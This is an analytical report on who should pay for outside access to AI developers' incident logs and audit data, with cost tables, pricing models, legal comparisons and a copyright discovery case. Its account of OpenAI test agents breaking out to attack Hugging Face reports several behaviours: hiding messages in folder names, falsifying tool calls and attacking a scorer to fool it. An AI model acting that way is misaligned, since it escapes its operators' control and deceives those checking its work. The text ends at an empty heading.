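# Funding and Pricing Access to the Safety Data of AI Developers

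## The records at issue, who holds them and who wants them

Safety data are the incident logs, safety records and audit data an AI developer holds that bear on the risks of its systems. The most important holders are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Regulators, outside evaluators, academic researchers, insurers, business customers and members of the public all have reasons to see some of these data. Giving them access costs money because staff must assemble the records, remove anything that could expose trade secrets or help an attacker, and supervise the readers, who then need time and computing power to analyze them. Who pays for this work affects which incidents come to light, who gets access and how much is published.

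A requester is a person or body that asks to see safety data. An access office, which may belong to a developer, a regulator or a third party, vets requesters and gives them the data. Few standing schemes for such access exist in AI. As of December 2026, most outside access still depends on an invitation from the developer, although new laws in the United States and Europe are beginning to give public authorities a right to part of the record.

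### Three kinds of record

An incident log records an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and includes the transcripts, system versions and actions needed to reconstruct it. For example, a log might contain the transcript of a test run in which a model reached the open internet against its operator's intention, along with the model version and the commands the model ran.

Safety records are the documents about risk that a developer produces in the ordinary course of its work, such as test results, risk assessments, monitoring alerts and notes of decisions. One example is the assessment a developer writes before it lets its own engineers use an unreleased model.

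Audit data are the evidence an outside examiner collects or is shown, and the findings drawn from it. An evaluator is an outside organisation that examines a developer's models, records or practices and reports on them. It may write a long private report for the developer and a shorter one for the public. Both reports are audit data, and so are the transcripts they draw on.

Developers create incident logs and mostly keep them in-house. A victim's server logs show what reached its machines, but not what the model was doing beforehand. Most safety records have no copy outside the developer. After an audit, the evaluator keeps its findings, but the raw evidence usually stays with the developer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that because developers hold the data, logs and models,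 they largely decide what outsiders assess, who does it and what gets published.

### What the Hugging Face break-in left behind

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, and carries out many steps without a person directing each one.) OpenAI had the agents working on ExploitGym, a collection of cybersecurity problems, in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off.

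OpenAI described the sequence of events in a technical report published on 26 August. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A second alert on 5 July led responders to an administrator-level compromise of Artifactory, the software-package server that the agents shared. They took the server offline and preserved its storage. Testing resumed on 7 July. Between 11 and 13 July, agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. The public knows about the two early alerts and the advice not to stop the run because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

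*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, gives the fullest description of the logs. Agents had passed notes to one another in the names of folders on the Artifactory server. OpenAI's copy of the relevant storage held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of them had the prefix the agents used for messages, and together these made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files. OpenAI also supplied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and raw chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts) from one agent's run. Many were millions of tokens (word fragments) long.

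Even this record was incomplete. Resets of the agents' working environments had wiped parts of many transcripts, over 7 percent of transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, and individual actions had no timestamps. METR estimated that the record covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board during the week it studied. It thought agents were unlikely to have altered the stored messages before OpenAI copied them, but could not rule this out.

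How much of this a person saw depended on their relationship with OpenAI. The company's investigators worked with outside counsel and the security firm CrowdStrike. The three evaluators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They read the transcripts unredacted and questioned nine researchers, but they could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. Instead, they requested datasets, which OpenAI supplied. The two sides had agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were out of scope. Hugging Face and JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, dealt with OpenAI on the issues that directly concerned them, which were stolen credentials for Hugging Face and software flaws for JFrog.

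OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page one. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's report contained no code and left out both the prompt its researchers had given the agents and the agents' messages that its staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI could redact anything not already public except the outline of the engagement, though METR attests that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that it knew a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected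 its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

Hugging Face also had records. In its first notice, it counted more than 17,000 automated actions, KQED reported, and its later post-mortem included lines of code and evidence from its own systems. Fortune (2026), which had that post-mortem, reported that the models had been looking for the test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded from the transcripts that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A victim's server logs probably could not have settled which account was right.

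### What the law makes developers report or open

No American state obtained these records through a legal right to them. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, Mission Local reported. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the breakouts Anthropic and Meta disclosed days later did not trigger the law either.

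In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had foreseen the difficulty in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share one definition of a reportable "critical safety incident", with four categories. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk. All of those conditions must hold, and the last is hard to establish where nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited. Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting duty is meant to prompt an investigation, but a company often cannot tell whether the conditions hold until it has investigated.

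OpenAI has itself asked California to widen the law. The wording quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* would require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November (Ziosi et al., 2026), still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California needs to secure.

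Under a federal bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would count as an incident even without any injury. The bill's definitions do not explain "loss of control", so lawyers could dispute whether the July break-in would have qualified, but that would be easier to argue than under the state laws. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident once they had enough facts for a reasonable belief that it had occurred. On OpenAI's chronology, the 72 hours might have started on 20 July, or arguably on 5 July, when responders found the compromised server.

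The bill has not become law. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported its introduction in July, and Kalkar and colleagues still class it as a proposal. Since then Democrats have won both chambers of the next Congress, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that the shape of any AI legislation is unclear. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes a clause that would bar states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting, and identifies SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets.

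New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). The law sets up a state oversight office, to be funded by a charge on developers.

| Law | Status, December 2026 | What developers must report or open | Who may read it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services, which may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | Mission Local; Arnold and Llerena |
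| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, on the same definition as California's | State authorities | Arnold and Llerena; Mondaq |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Critical safety incidents, on the same definition; a yearly audit by an independent third party | State authorities and the auditor | Kalkar and colleagues; Arnold and Llerena |
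| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026; evaluators need state designation by 2028 | Nothing: no developer has to obtain an evaluation | Nobody gains a right to records | Kalkar and colleagues |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registration by 2029 | Nothing: the duty to register falls on AI auditors | Nobody gains a right to records | Kalkar and colleagues |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force; Code voluntary | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | European AI Office, under a duty of confidentiality; foreign authorities by agreement | Articles 55 and 78 of the Act; Arnold and Llerena |
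| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, not enacted | Incidents within 72 hours; quarterly summaries on internal use; a yearly audit; for the largest developers, an outside assessment at least every six months | Commerce Department staff with a need to know; state attorneys general who opt in; the public, in redacted or aggregated form | House of Representatives |

California's quarterly duty reaches furthest into a developer's ordinary safety records, but it requires only a summary, and the full assessment stays with the developer. According to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page from the state's emergency office, Cal OES, a large developer may also propose a different reasonable schedule.

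The public cannot obtain even the summary, because SB 53 (text on CounselStack) exempts incident reports, reports on internal-use risk and employees' whistleblowing reports from the California Public Records Act. The law also requires officials to weigh trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security before they pass anything on, and CalMatters (2025) noted that legislators too may receive redacted copies. There is a fair case for some secrecy, since a good incident report may describe a working attack, and a company that expects publication has reason to write less. But Arnold and Llerena observe that the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. They also complain that some states restrict sharing of what they learn about internal use, so government pays to collect the information but forgoes most of the benefit.

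Audits give deeper access to fewer people. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, but the developer could require the review to take place on its own premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The developer would have to publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and keep the full version for as long as it had a frontier model deployed and for five years afterward.

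In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which includes free access for certain outside evaluators. Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, so an American regulator might learn from the Commission about an incident at an American company.

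### Requesters with no right of access

These laws give access to officials and, where an audit is compulsory, to auditors. Everyone else has to ask. Safety researchers want raw transcripts, because an agent's reasoning helps them judge whether the same behaviour will recur. An insurer would mainly want to know how often incidents happen and what they cost, across enough companies and years to set a premium. A firm that runs the same software as the victim needs little more than the technical details of the flaw, but it needs them quickly. Businesses that build on a developer's models need evidence about their own use of those models, and Kalkar and colleagues find that they rarely get the information from the developer that they need to test that use.

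Most schemes put journalists and the wider public last, though the July break-in gives some reason to reconsider. Arnold and Llerena credit outside experts, including academics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors, with publicly raising many of the questions an investigation had to answer: how strong the closed environment was, what incentives the prompt created, and whether earlier incidents had given warning. In its report, OpenAI answered the question about earlier incidents but omitted the prompt.

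### Producing, serving and examining the records

Three kinds of work need paying for, and each can have a different payer.

Producing the records involves logging, storage and the work of making raw files usable. On their first two visits, METR and Redwood worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a broader search and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set. OpenAI told the evaluators that it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct the missing timestamps, so the evaluators estimated them.

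Giving outsiders access to the records means vetting them, providing a secure place to work, answering their questions and settling what they may publish. At OpenAI, it also meant raising the evaluators' usage limit for its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

The third cost is examining the records, and in this case it was large. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they used AI agents, which ran on about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the three people then had to check as best they could. METR took no fee from OpenAI.

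Arnold and Llerena argue that once information exists, most of its cost has been paid. That is surely right for a two-page incident report that one agency forwards to another. The argument is less convincing for transcripts, which still cost a good deal to serve and examine after they are logged.

Some of these costs depend on the number of requests and some do not. Suppose an access office fits out a secure reading room and prepares one set of transcripts. The room and the preparation cost the same whether two teams come or twenty, and this is the fixed cost. Each further team has to pass vetting, needs supervision during its visit and takes away notes that somebody must check. That extra expense is the marginal cost. If the fixed cost is *F*, the marginal cost *c* and the number of requests *n*, then

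total cost = *F* + *cn*, and average cost = *F*/*n* + *c*.

If the office charges *c*, it recovers the added cost of each request, but somebody else has to pay *F*. Charging the average cost recovers everything, but the office then loses any team that values the data at more than *c* but less than the average, even though serving that team would cost only *c*.

The loss is real because reading information does not use it up. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaws its agents had exploited in Artifactory and helped test the repairs. One company can install the repaired version without leaving less of it for the next. A transcript can be shared in the same way, but desks in the reading room and the computing capacity needed to analyse the transcript can run short.

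The amount a requester would pay also doesn't show what a finding is worth to other people. Imagine that a university team with a small grant had found one of those flaws by reading the transcripts. The team could not have offered more than its grant for access, but the benefit would have gone to every organisation that runs the software and to their customers, none of whom took part in the purchase. A trading firm that wanted early word of trouble at a software supplier could easily have outbid the team and kept what it learned to itself.

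## Working out what access costs

An access office has to know its fixed and marginal costs before it can set a price. Eight kinds of work contribute to these costs. A developer would do some of this work even if no outsider asked for a record, because it needs the logs to run its business or because a law requires them, so an access scheme has no reason to pay for that part again.

| Cost item | Does it grow with requests? | Would the developer pay for it anyway? |
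|---|---|---|
| Keeping logs | No, but it grows with the volume of records | Mostly, for debugging, security and legal reporting |
| Finding and extracting records | Once for a shared collection, then again for each unusual request | Only as far as a mandatory report needs it |
| Removing personal data and trade secrets | Once for a shared collection, then again for each unusual request | Only for documents the law makes it publish |
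| Reviewing what would be dangerous to release | Once for a shared collection, then again for each publication | Only for documents the law makes it publish |
| Vetting requesters | Yes | No |
| Running a secure workspace | The platform is fixed; each team's machines are extra | No |
| Staff time for questions | Yes | No |
| Computing power for tests | Yes | Only for tests it would run itself |

The law covers only part of the first item. Europe's duty to document serious incidents and California's duty to file a short report probably don't require a developer to keep every transcript of a test that went wrong. If a scheme requires developers to keep full incident logs for years, the extra storage is a cost of the scheme, though probably a small one.

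For the access office, work on a shared collection is a fixed cost in that it does not depend on the number of visits, but it does rise with the number of incidents.

Removing personal data and reviewing for danger require different people. Software can find most names, email addresses and account numbers, but a security specialist has to read a passage of an agent's reasoning in context to decide whether it would help someone repeat an attack. Some of this work must also be done twice, once before a reader sees the records and again before the reader publishes. OpenAI and METR had to decide which quotations could appear in METR's public report on the Hugging Face break-in, and they would have had to do so however well the records had been prepared.

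Computing power can cost more than everything else on the list. A team may need it to analyse long transcripts, or to rerun the model and see whether the behaviour recurs. Reruns usually require the developer's own model, so the developer can set the price.

### What comparable services charge

Vivli, a nonprofit platform for sharing clinical trial data, charges most for depositing data. In 2025, academics at non-member institutions paid a one-time fee of $2,500 for a dataset under 100 gigabytes, rising in steps to $16,000 for one of two to four terabytes. The fee covers an initial consultation, cataloguing and ten years of secure storage. Vivli accepts only anonymised data, and depositors who want help anonymising theirs pay another $10,000, which is four-fifths of the resulting $12,500 total for the smallest datasets.

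Requesting data is free, and so is the first year in a standard workspace, according to Vivli's *Is there a cost to request or share data*. After that, the workspace costs $12 a day, or $4,380 a year. The next size up is free for 90 days and then costs $25 a day, while Vivli charges for larger machines from the first day. The most expensive machine with graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, costs $280 a day, or about $102,000 a year.

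The University of Michigan's Social Media Archive, SOMAR, runs a secure workspace in which researchers can study data from Meta's platforms. Each team pays a $1,000 setup fee and $371 a month, so the first year costs $5,452. The workspace has no internet connection, researchers cannot copy anything out of it, and staff check any file a team wants to bring in, usually within five to ten business days. Meta's *Secure computing platforms* lists the Michigan workspace as free until the end of 2025, and Meta's own workspace for the same data as still free. The computers and staff at Michigan also cost money before 2026, but researchers didn't pay for them.

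Michigan's fee doesn't cover all of the vetting. According to SOMAR (2026), Meta has handled all applications for its data since December 2025, so Meta bears the cost of deciding who qualifies. There is also some doubt about whether the fee is per team or per user. Meta and the archive's main page give the price per team, but the archive's instructions for people using Meta's data give the same sums per "user", which would raise the price for a team of five from $5,452 to $27,260. The per-team price is more likely to be right.

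Other secure workspaces cost about the same. CHRR (2024), a research centre at Ohio State University, charged $4,475 for the first year: $2,500 for setup, $150 a month for maintenance, and $175 for one user's account and first annual licence. In Australia, a project with one standard machine cost A$4,012 a year before tax at the March 2022 prices in AIHW's *SURE data access costs*. A plain secure workspace in the United States therefore costs a research team roughly $4,400 to $5,500 a year.

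The workspace figures apply fairly well to safety data, because a team reading incident logs would need the same locked-down machines and the same checks on what leaves them. Vivli's anonymisation fee is a weaker guide. A clinical trial produces tables with labelled columns, so whoever cleans them knows where to look for a patient's date of birth, but a password or a customer's name can appear anywhere in an agent's transcript. Neither Vivli nor Michigan lists a charge for judging whether a record would help an attacker.

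Research on AI developers' safety data can take far more computing than Michigan or Vivli provides. Michigan offers researchers small models that run without an internet connection, and each chip in Vivli's machines has 16 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a frontier model. METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 in model credits on OpenAI's transcripts, enough to pay for almost four years on Vivli's most expensive graphics machine.

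### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The fullest public argument over the cost of access to an AI developer's logs comes from a copyright case. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI in New York. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduces their articles for its users. In May 2024 they asked for the conversations related to their work.

OpenAI replied that it could not readily search the conversations. In a brief to the court, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses conversations before moving them to long-term offline storage, after which only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. It said it would have to decompress and process billions of conversations to find every one that mentioned The New York Times. The two sides agreed to use a sample instead. The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked the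 court for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then began retrieving, decompressing and de-identifying them.

In October 2025 the publishers asked for the whole sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI wanted to search it first and hand over only the relevant conversations. The publishers had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of ChatGPT conversations would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

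By this stage, expense was a small part of the dispute. OpenAI was already de-identifying the entire sample, so handing over all of it would have added little work. It objected mainly on privacy grounds. In an updated brief that December, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that de-identification removes names, contact details and identifying numbers but leaves whatever a user wrote about their finances or immigration status. An access office would face the same problem with safety data. Automated removal of identifiers is cheap, but it doesn't make a record harmless, and reviewing 20 million conversations more closely would have cost far more.

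The court sided with the publishers. Magistrate Judge Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI on 7 November to produce all 20 million conversations by 14 November, or within seven days of completing de-identification. She declined in December to reconsider. According to OpenAI's updated brief, she found that production would impose only a "minimal burden", and that even conversations containing none of the publishers' text were relevant to OpenAI's defences. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he considered users sufficiently protected by the limit on the sample, the de-identification and an existing protective order.

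In July 2026 the publishers accused OpenAI of misleading the court about the burden. Their motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026) quotes a May 2025 declaration in which an OpenAI witness, Vincent Monaco, said that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of conversation logs and would need to design a custom system. The publishers allege that OpenAI already held de-identified logs it could search, and that they learned this only in April 2026, when Monaco testified for a second time. Judge Wang had ordered the second session after finding him unprepared at the first. What Monaco admitted is blacked out in the public copy of the motion.

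OpenAI disputes its opponents' charge of exaggeration. It called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement that Crane-Newman quotes in full in *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI*. Her newspaper, the New York Daily News, is one of the plaintiffs. In August, OpenAI told the judge that it had not misrepresented its ability to search, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026).

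These logs come from a frontier developer, so the case is a closer guide to safety data than any clinical archive. But two differences affect the cost. Members of the public wrote these conversations, whereas the log of an internal test would contain less private information and more that an attacker could use. A court can also compel an engineer to testify about what the company's systems can do, which most access offices could not.

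### How a holder can overstate the cost

A developer can inflate an estimate without inventing any expenses. One way, described in the publishers' accusation, is to quote the cost of building a tool that already exists. Another is to price the broadest version of a request. Twenty million conversations are one-seventieth of the 1.4 billion that the publishers first proposed, and the court would have learned little about the cost of providing the smaller number from an estimate for the larger one.

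The cost of access also depends on how a company stores its records. Compressing old conversations presumably saves OpenAI money, but it makes later searches more expensive, and that expense then looks like a cost of access. Even if the motive is innocent, an access scheme could require developers to keep incident logs searchable from the start, which would cost far less than restoring them later.

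A holder can also shift costs to the requester, and these don't appear in the holder's accounts. OpenAI proposed that the publishers' lawyers inspect its training data on laptops in one room in San Francisco, and the court agreed after OpenAI said it had no efficient search tools. The publishers complain of repeated cross-country trips and want OpenAI to pay for the time their lawyers and experts spent there.

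Checking should start with an itemised account that gives the hours, hourly rate, machine time and number of records for each kind of work. The account should also show which expenses would not arise if nobody asked for access, and whether an earlier requester has already paid for the same preparation. If a file costs $30,000 to prepare and the office charges each of ten teams that amount, it collects $300,000 for $30,000 of work, even though each invoice looks reasonable on its own.

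An outside auditor can't tell from the accounts whether the developer has left a search tool off the list. To find out, the auditor needs to question the engineers who run the systems and see which searches the developer already makes for its own purposes. The auditor could also ask for a trial in which the developer extracts and redacts a thousand randomly chosen records while someone times the work. A trial would give a fair estimate of the cost per record, but a poor estimate of the cost of rare and difficult cases.

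Benchmark rates take less work to apply. An office that wanted $50,000 a year for a plain workspace would have to explain why Michigan charges about a ninth of that. For staff time, OneHealthPort's *Clinical Data Repository Data Product Pricing* sets a minimum of $7,500, which covers up to 40 hours of preparing an extract of clinical data, and then $1,750 for each further ten hours. A buyer who uses all the hours pays $187.50 an hour for the first 40 and $175 an hour after that. Other developers' conduct can also serve as a benchmark. Judge Wang asked why OpenAI should not follow a California case in which Anthropic had to produce a sample of five million records. OpenAI answered that Anthropic had volunteered the whole sample, so the court there never had to weigh users' privacy.

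But a published price may differ from the cost of providing access. Michigan charged nothing until this year, and a developer held to that price in 2025 could rightly have objected. Some work, such as security review of an agent's transcripts, has no comparable service, and a low official rate would tempt the holder to do it badly.

### An invented access office

The following example and its amounts are invented. An access office holds safety data from several developers and prepares the records of 100 incidents a year for approved researchers. Its fixed cost is $6 million a year and its marginal cost is $20,000 per research project. The developers keep the original logs for their own purposes, so these costs exclude that expense. A staff member costs $250,000 a year including overheads, or about $150 per working hour.

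| Invented office: item | Cost |
|---|---|
| **Fixed, per year** | |
| Six engineers to extract and index records | $1,500,000 |
| Six reviewers to remove personal data, trade secrets and dangerous detail | $1,500,000 |
| Workspace platform, security monitoring and testing | $1,200,000 |
| Storage, and computing to process the collection | $800,000 |
| Management, lawyers and an outside audit of the accounts | $1,000,000 |
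| **Total fixed cost** | **$6,000,000** |
| **Marginal, per project** | |
| Vetting the team, 20 hours | $3,000 |
| Extracting records outside the shared collection, 30 hours | $4,500 |
| Answering questions, 20 hours | $3,000 |
| Checking notes and drafts before release, 20 hours | $3,000 |
| A year's workspace and a little extra computing | $6,500 |
| **Total marginal cost** | **$20,000** |

The first, second and fourth fixed items together cost $38,000 per incident. Vivli's most expensive listed deposit with anonymisation costs $26,000. The hypothetical office spends nearly 50% more, which seems reasonable to cover free text and a security review that clinical data don't need. It could easily be too little for a large incident. A few cases the size of the Hugging Face break-in could occupy the six reviewers for most of a year.

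The marginal cost is closer to real prices. Michigan's first-year charge accounts for $5,452 of the last item, and the remainder would buy three weeks on Vivli's smallest graphics machine. At OneHealthPort's rates, the 90 hours of staff time would cost $16,250 instead of $13,500, raising the total to $22,750. But Michigan's fee already includes some staff support, so the invented figure counts a few hours twice.

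The $20,000 does not cover heavy computing. An investigation on the scale of METR's would need 20 times the project's entire marginal cost in model credits alone. The invented office therefore assumes such teams bring their own computing budget or get credits from a developer.

The split between fixed and marginal cost also depends on how the office works. The hypothetical office spends $8 million a year on 100 projects. Suppose its six reviewers cannot review the collection once for everybody and have to repeat their work for each project, at $15,000 per project. The fixed cost falls from $6 million to $4.5 million, and the marginal cost rises from $20,000 to $35,000. The total for 100 projects is still $8 million, but for 200 it is $11.5 million instead of $10 million.

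## Choosing the price a requester pays

Once an access office knows its costs, it must decide how much to charge requesters. It can charge nothing, the marginal cost, or the average cost, which recovers its full costs. It can add a margin to the average cost, usually to give the holder a return on what it spent producing the records. It can also charge some users more than others, for instance insurers more than universities.

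The invented office from the previous section has a fixed cost of $6 million a year and a marginal cost of $20,000 per project. Suppose now that the number of projects depends on the price:

*q* = 300 − 2*p*

Here *q* is the number of projects a year and *p* is the price in thousands of dollars, so each $1,000 increase in price means two fewer projects a year. These demand figures are invented too.

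| Invented office: pricing rule | Price per project | Projects a year | Fees collected | Total cost | Needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 300 | $0 | $12.0 million | $12.0 million |
| Marginal cost | $20,000 | 260 | $5.2 million | $11.2 million | $6.0 million |
| Full cost recovery | $50,000 | 200 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million | Nothing |
| Cost plus a 10 percent margin | $57,800 | 184 | $10.7 million | $9.7 million | Nothing; $1.0 million surplus |
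| Highest possible profit | $85,000 | 130 | $11.1 million | $8.6 million | Nothing; $2.5 million surplus |

At $50,000, each of the 200 teams covers the $20,000 cost of its own project and contributes $30,000 towards the fixed cost, and these contributions total exactly $6 million. But 60 teams that would have come at $20,000 stay away. They were willing to pay between $20,000 and $50,000, or $35,000 on average, for access that costs the office $20,000 to provide. The loss is therefore about $15,000 per project, or $900,000 a year, even if the research would have benefited only those teams.

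### The case for charging

Some requesters will make money from what they read. An insurer could use incident logs to price its policies, and a security company could build a product on them. If access is free, whoever funds the office subsidizes these firms, and it is hard to see why taxpayers should do that.

A price also discourages idle requests. Each project in the invented office takes 90 hours of staff time, and when access is free, 40 teams apply whose projects are worth less to them than the $20,000 each project costs. But a price deters serious requesters too if they can't afford it. A doctoral student with a good question and no grant would drop out before a bank with a vague one. To discourage idle requests, an office could instead ask for a short research plan, or take a deposit and return it when the team finishes its work.

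The third argument is that fees make an office more independent. A legislature can cut the office's budget in a bad year, and a developer that funds it voluntarily can stop, but fees keep coming in as long as people want the records. Demand may fall from one year to the next, though, and the office's fixed costs will not fall to match.

### The case for marginal cost or less

In a study for the British government, *Models of Public Sector Information Provision via Trading Funds*, Newbery, Bently and Pollock (2008) made the economists' case for low prices. Trading funds are government operations that must meet most of their costs from their own income. The study covered the six that sold the most information, including the mapping agency Ordnance Survey, the weather service and the company register. It compared four pricing rules: the profit-maximising price, average cost, marginal cost and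 zero.

The three economists had enough data to analyse only some of the products, mostly bulk digital data. For most of those, they found that society would gain from pricing at marginal cost, even after paying for the subsidy. They put the subsidy at around £1 million for the weather service and the Hydrographic Office, and at much more for Ordnance Survey, which earned about £110 million a year from information. The registers could probably make up the loss from their registration fees. For many other products, probably most, they recommended no change.

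The reasoning starts from the fact that when the price falls, existing users save exactly what the seller loses. That part is only a transfer. The gain comes from the new users, and against it stands the cost of raising the subsidy, because taxes do some damage of their own to the economy. If we leave out the time users take to respond, the tax on their extra profits and any users who are themselves part of government, the study's test for moving to marginal cost comes down to

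*λ* × *ε* × (*p* − *c*) / 2*p* ≥ *α*

where *p* is the cost-recovery price and *c* the marginal cost. The elasticity *ε* is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by one percent. The damage done by raising one more dollar of public money, beyond the dollar itself, is *α*. The multiplier *λ* is the ratio of the full benefit of extra use to the benefit that buyers' own willingness to pay would suggest.

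In the invented office, *ε* is 0.5 at a price of $50,000, and (*p* − *c*)/2*p* is 0.3, so the left side is 0.15*λ*. If only the teams' own valuations count, *λ* is 1, and marginal-cost pricing is worthwhile as long as raising a public dollar does no more than 15 cents of damage. If the full benefit is twice what the teams would pay, the limit rises to 30 cents. The full version of the test is also easier to pass when part of the fee income comes from public budgets, because the government is then partly paying itself. Many university teams, for example, would pay for access out of public grants.

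Much therefore depends on *λ*, and Newbery and colleagues give several reasons to expect it to exceed 1. A firm that buys data and sells a product made from it will pay no more than its own profit, although its customers also benefit. In the study's simplest model, the total benefit is one and a half times what the firm would pay. Innovations also build on one another. If each innovator captures only half of the value that the next one creates, a first user who would pay $20,000 may be supporting $160,000 of value three steps later. Some projects also have many participants who each need their own licence. Ten groups studying one incident together would owe the invented office $500,000 at the full-cost price if it charged each group separately. If the joint project were worth $300,000, it would not happen, even though one organisation could do the same work for a single fee.

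Safety research probably has a high multiplier, because most of the benefit of finding a flaw goes to people who did not pay for the access. But there are no good figures for the multiplier, so an advocate of free access can always assume a larger one.

The British study is a weaker guide to the choice between marginal cost and zero. Copying a digital map costs almost nothing, so the two prices were the same for most of the products it analysed. It also assumed that anyone who bought data at marginal cost could pass it on freely. An access office could not let readers pass on an agent's transcripts, and every new team costs it another $20,000. Cutting the price from $20,000 to zero brings in 40 more projects, which cost $800,000 to serve and are worth $400,000 to the teams. To make up the difference, other people would have to gain $400,000, or $10,000 per added project. Free access also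 doubles the outside funding needed, from $6 million to $12 million. If raising each public dollar does 15 cents of damage, the extra funding does $900,000 of damage, and each of the 40 projects then has to bring other people $32,500 in benefits. Some would bring far more, but many would bring nothing. Free access for everyone is therefore harder to justify than a price of $20,000, though it would save the office the expense of billing.

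The study also used a distinction from Britain's competition authority, the Office of Fair Trading, which called information "unrefined" if nobody else could supply it and "refined" once the holder had done something to it that another organisation could also have done. Newbery and colleagues favoured charging marginal cost for unrefined information and leaving the prices of most refined products alone. An access office could use the same distinction, providing transcripts at marginal cost but charging a commercial price for custom statistics, which an approved outside team could also produce from the transcripts.

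Full cost recovery also lacks an exact definition, which is another weakness. The seller has to decide how many years to spread an investment over, whether to count marketing, and how to value its data as an asset that should earn a return. The British trading funds generally had to earn a minimum return of between 3.5 and 5.5 percent. The government's auditor had qualified Ordnance Survey's accounts since 1999–2000 because the auditor and the agency disagreed about whether the cost of its map database belonged on the balance sheet. The invented office could exploit the same vagueness by valuing its archive at $44.5 million and claiming a 5.5 percent return. It could then charge the profit-maximising $85,000 and describe the entire surplus as a cost.

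According to the study, quality depends mainly on how a body is governed and regulated, which a government can decide separately from the price. This answers a common objection to subsidy, that a body with no need to please paying customers will let its work slip. The government announced a further review rather than simply adopting the recommendations. Pollock's *Trading Fund Review Announced* quotes its aim of a price that balances wide access against a contribution from users.

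### Charging some users more

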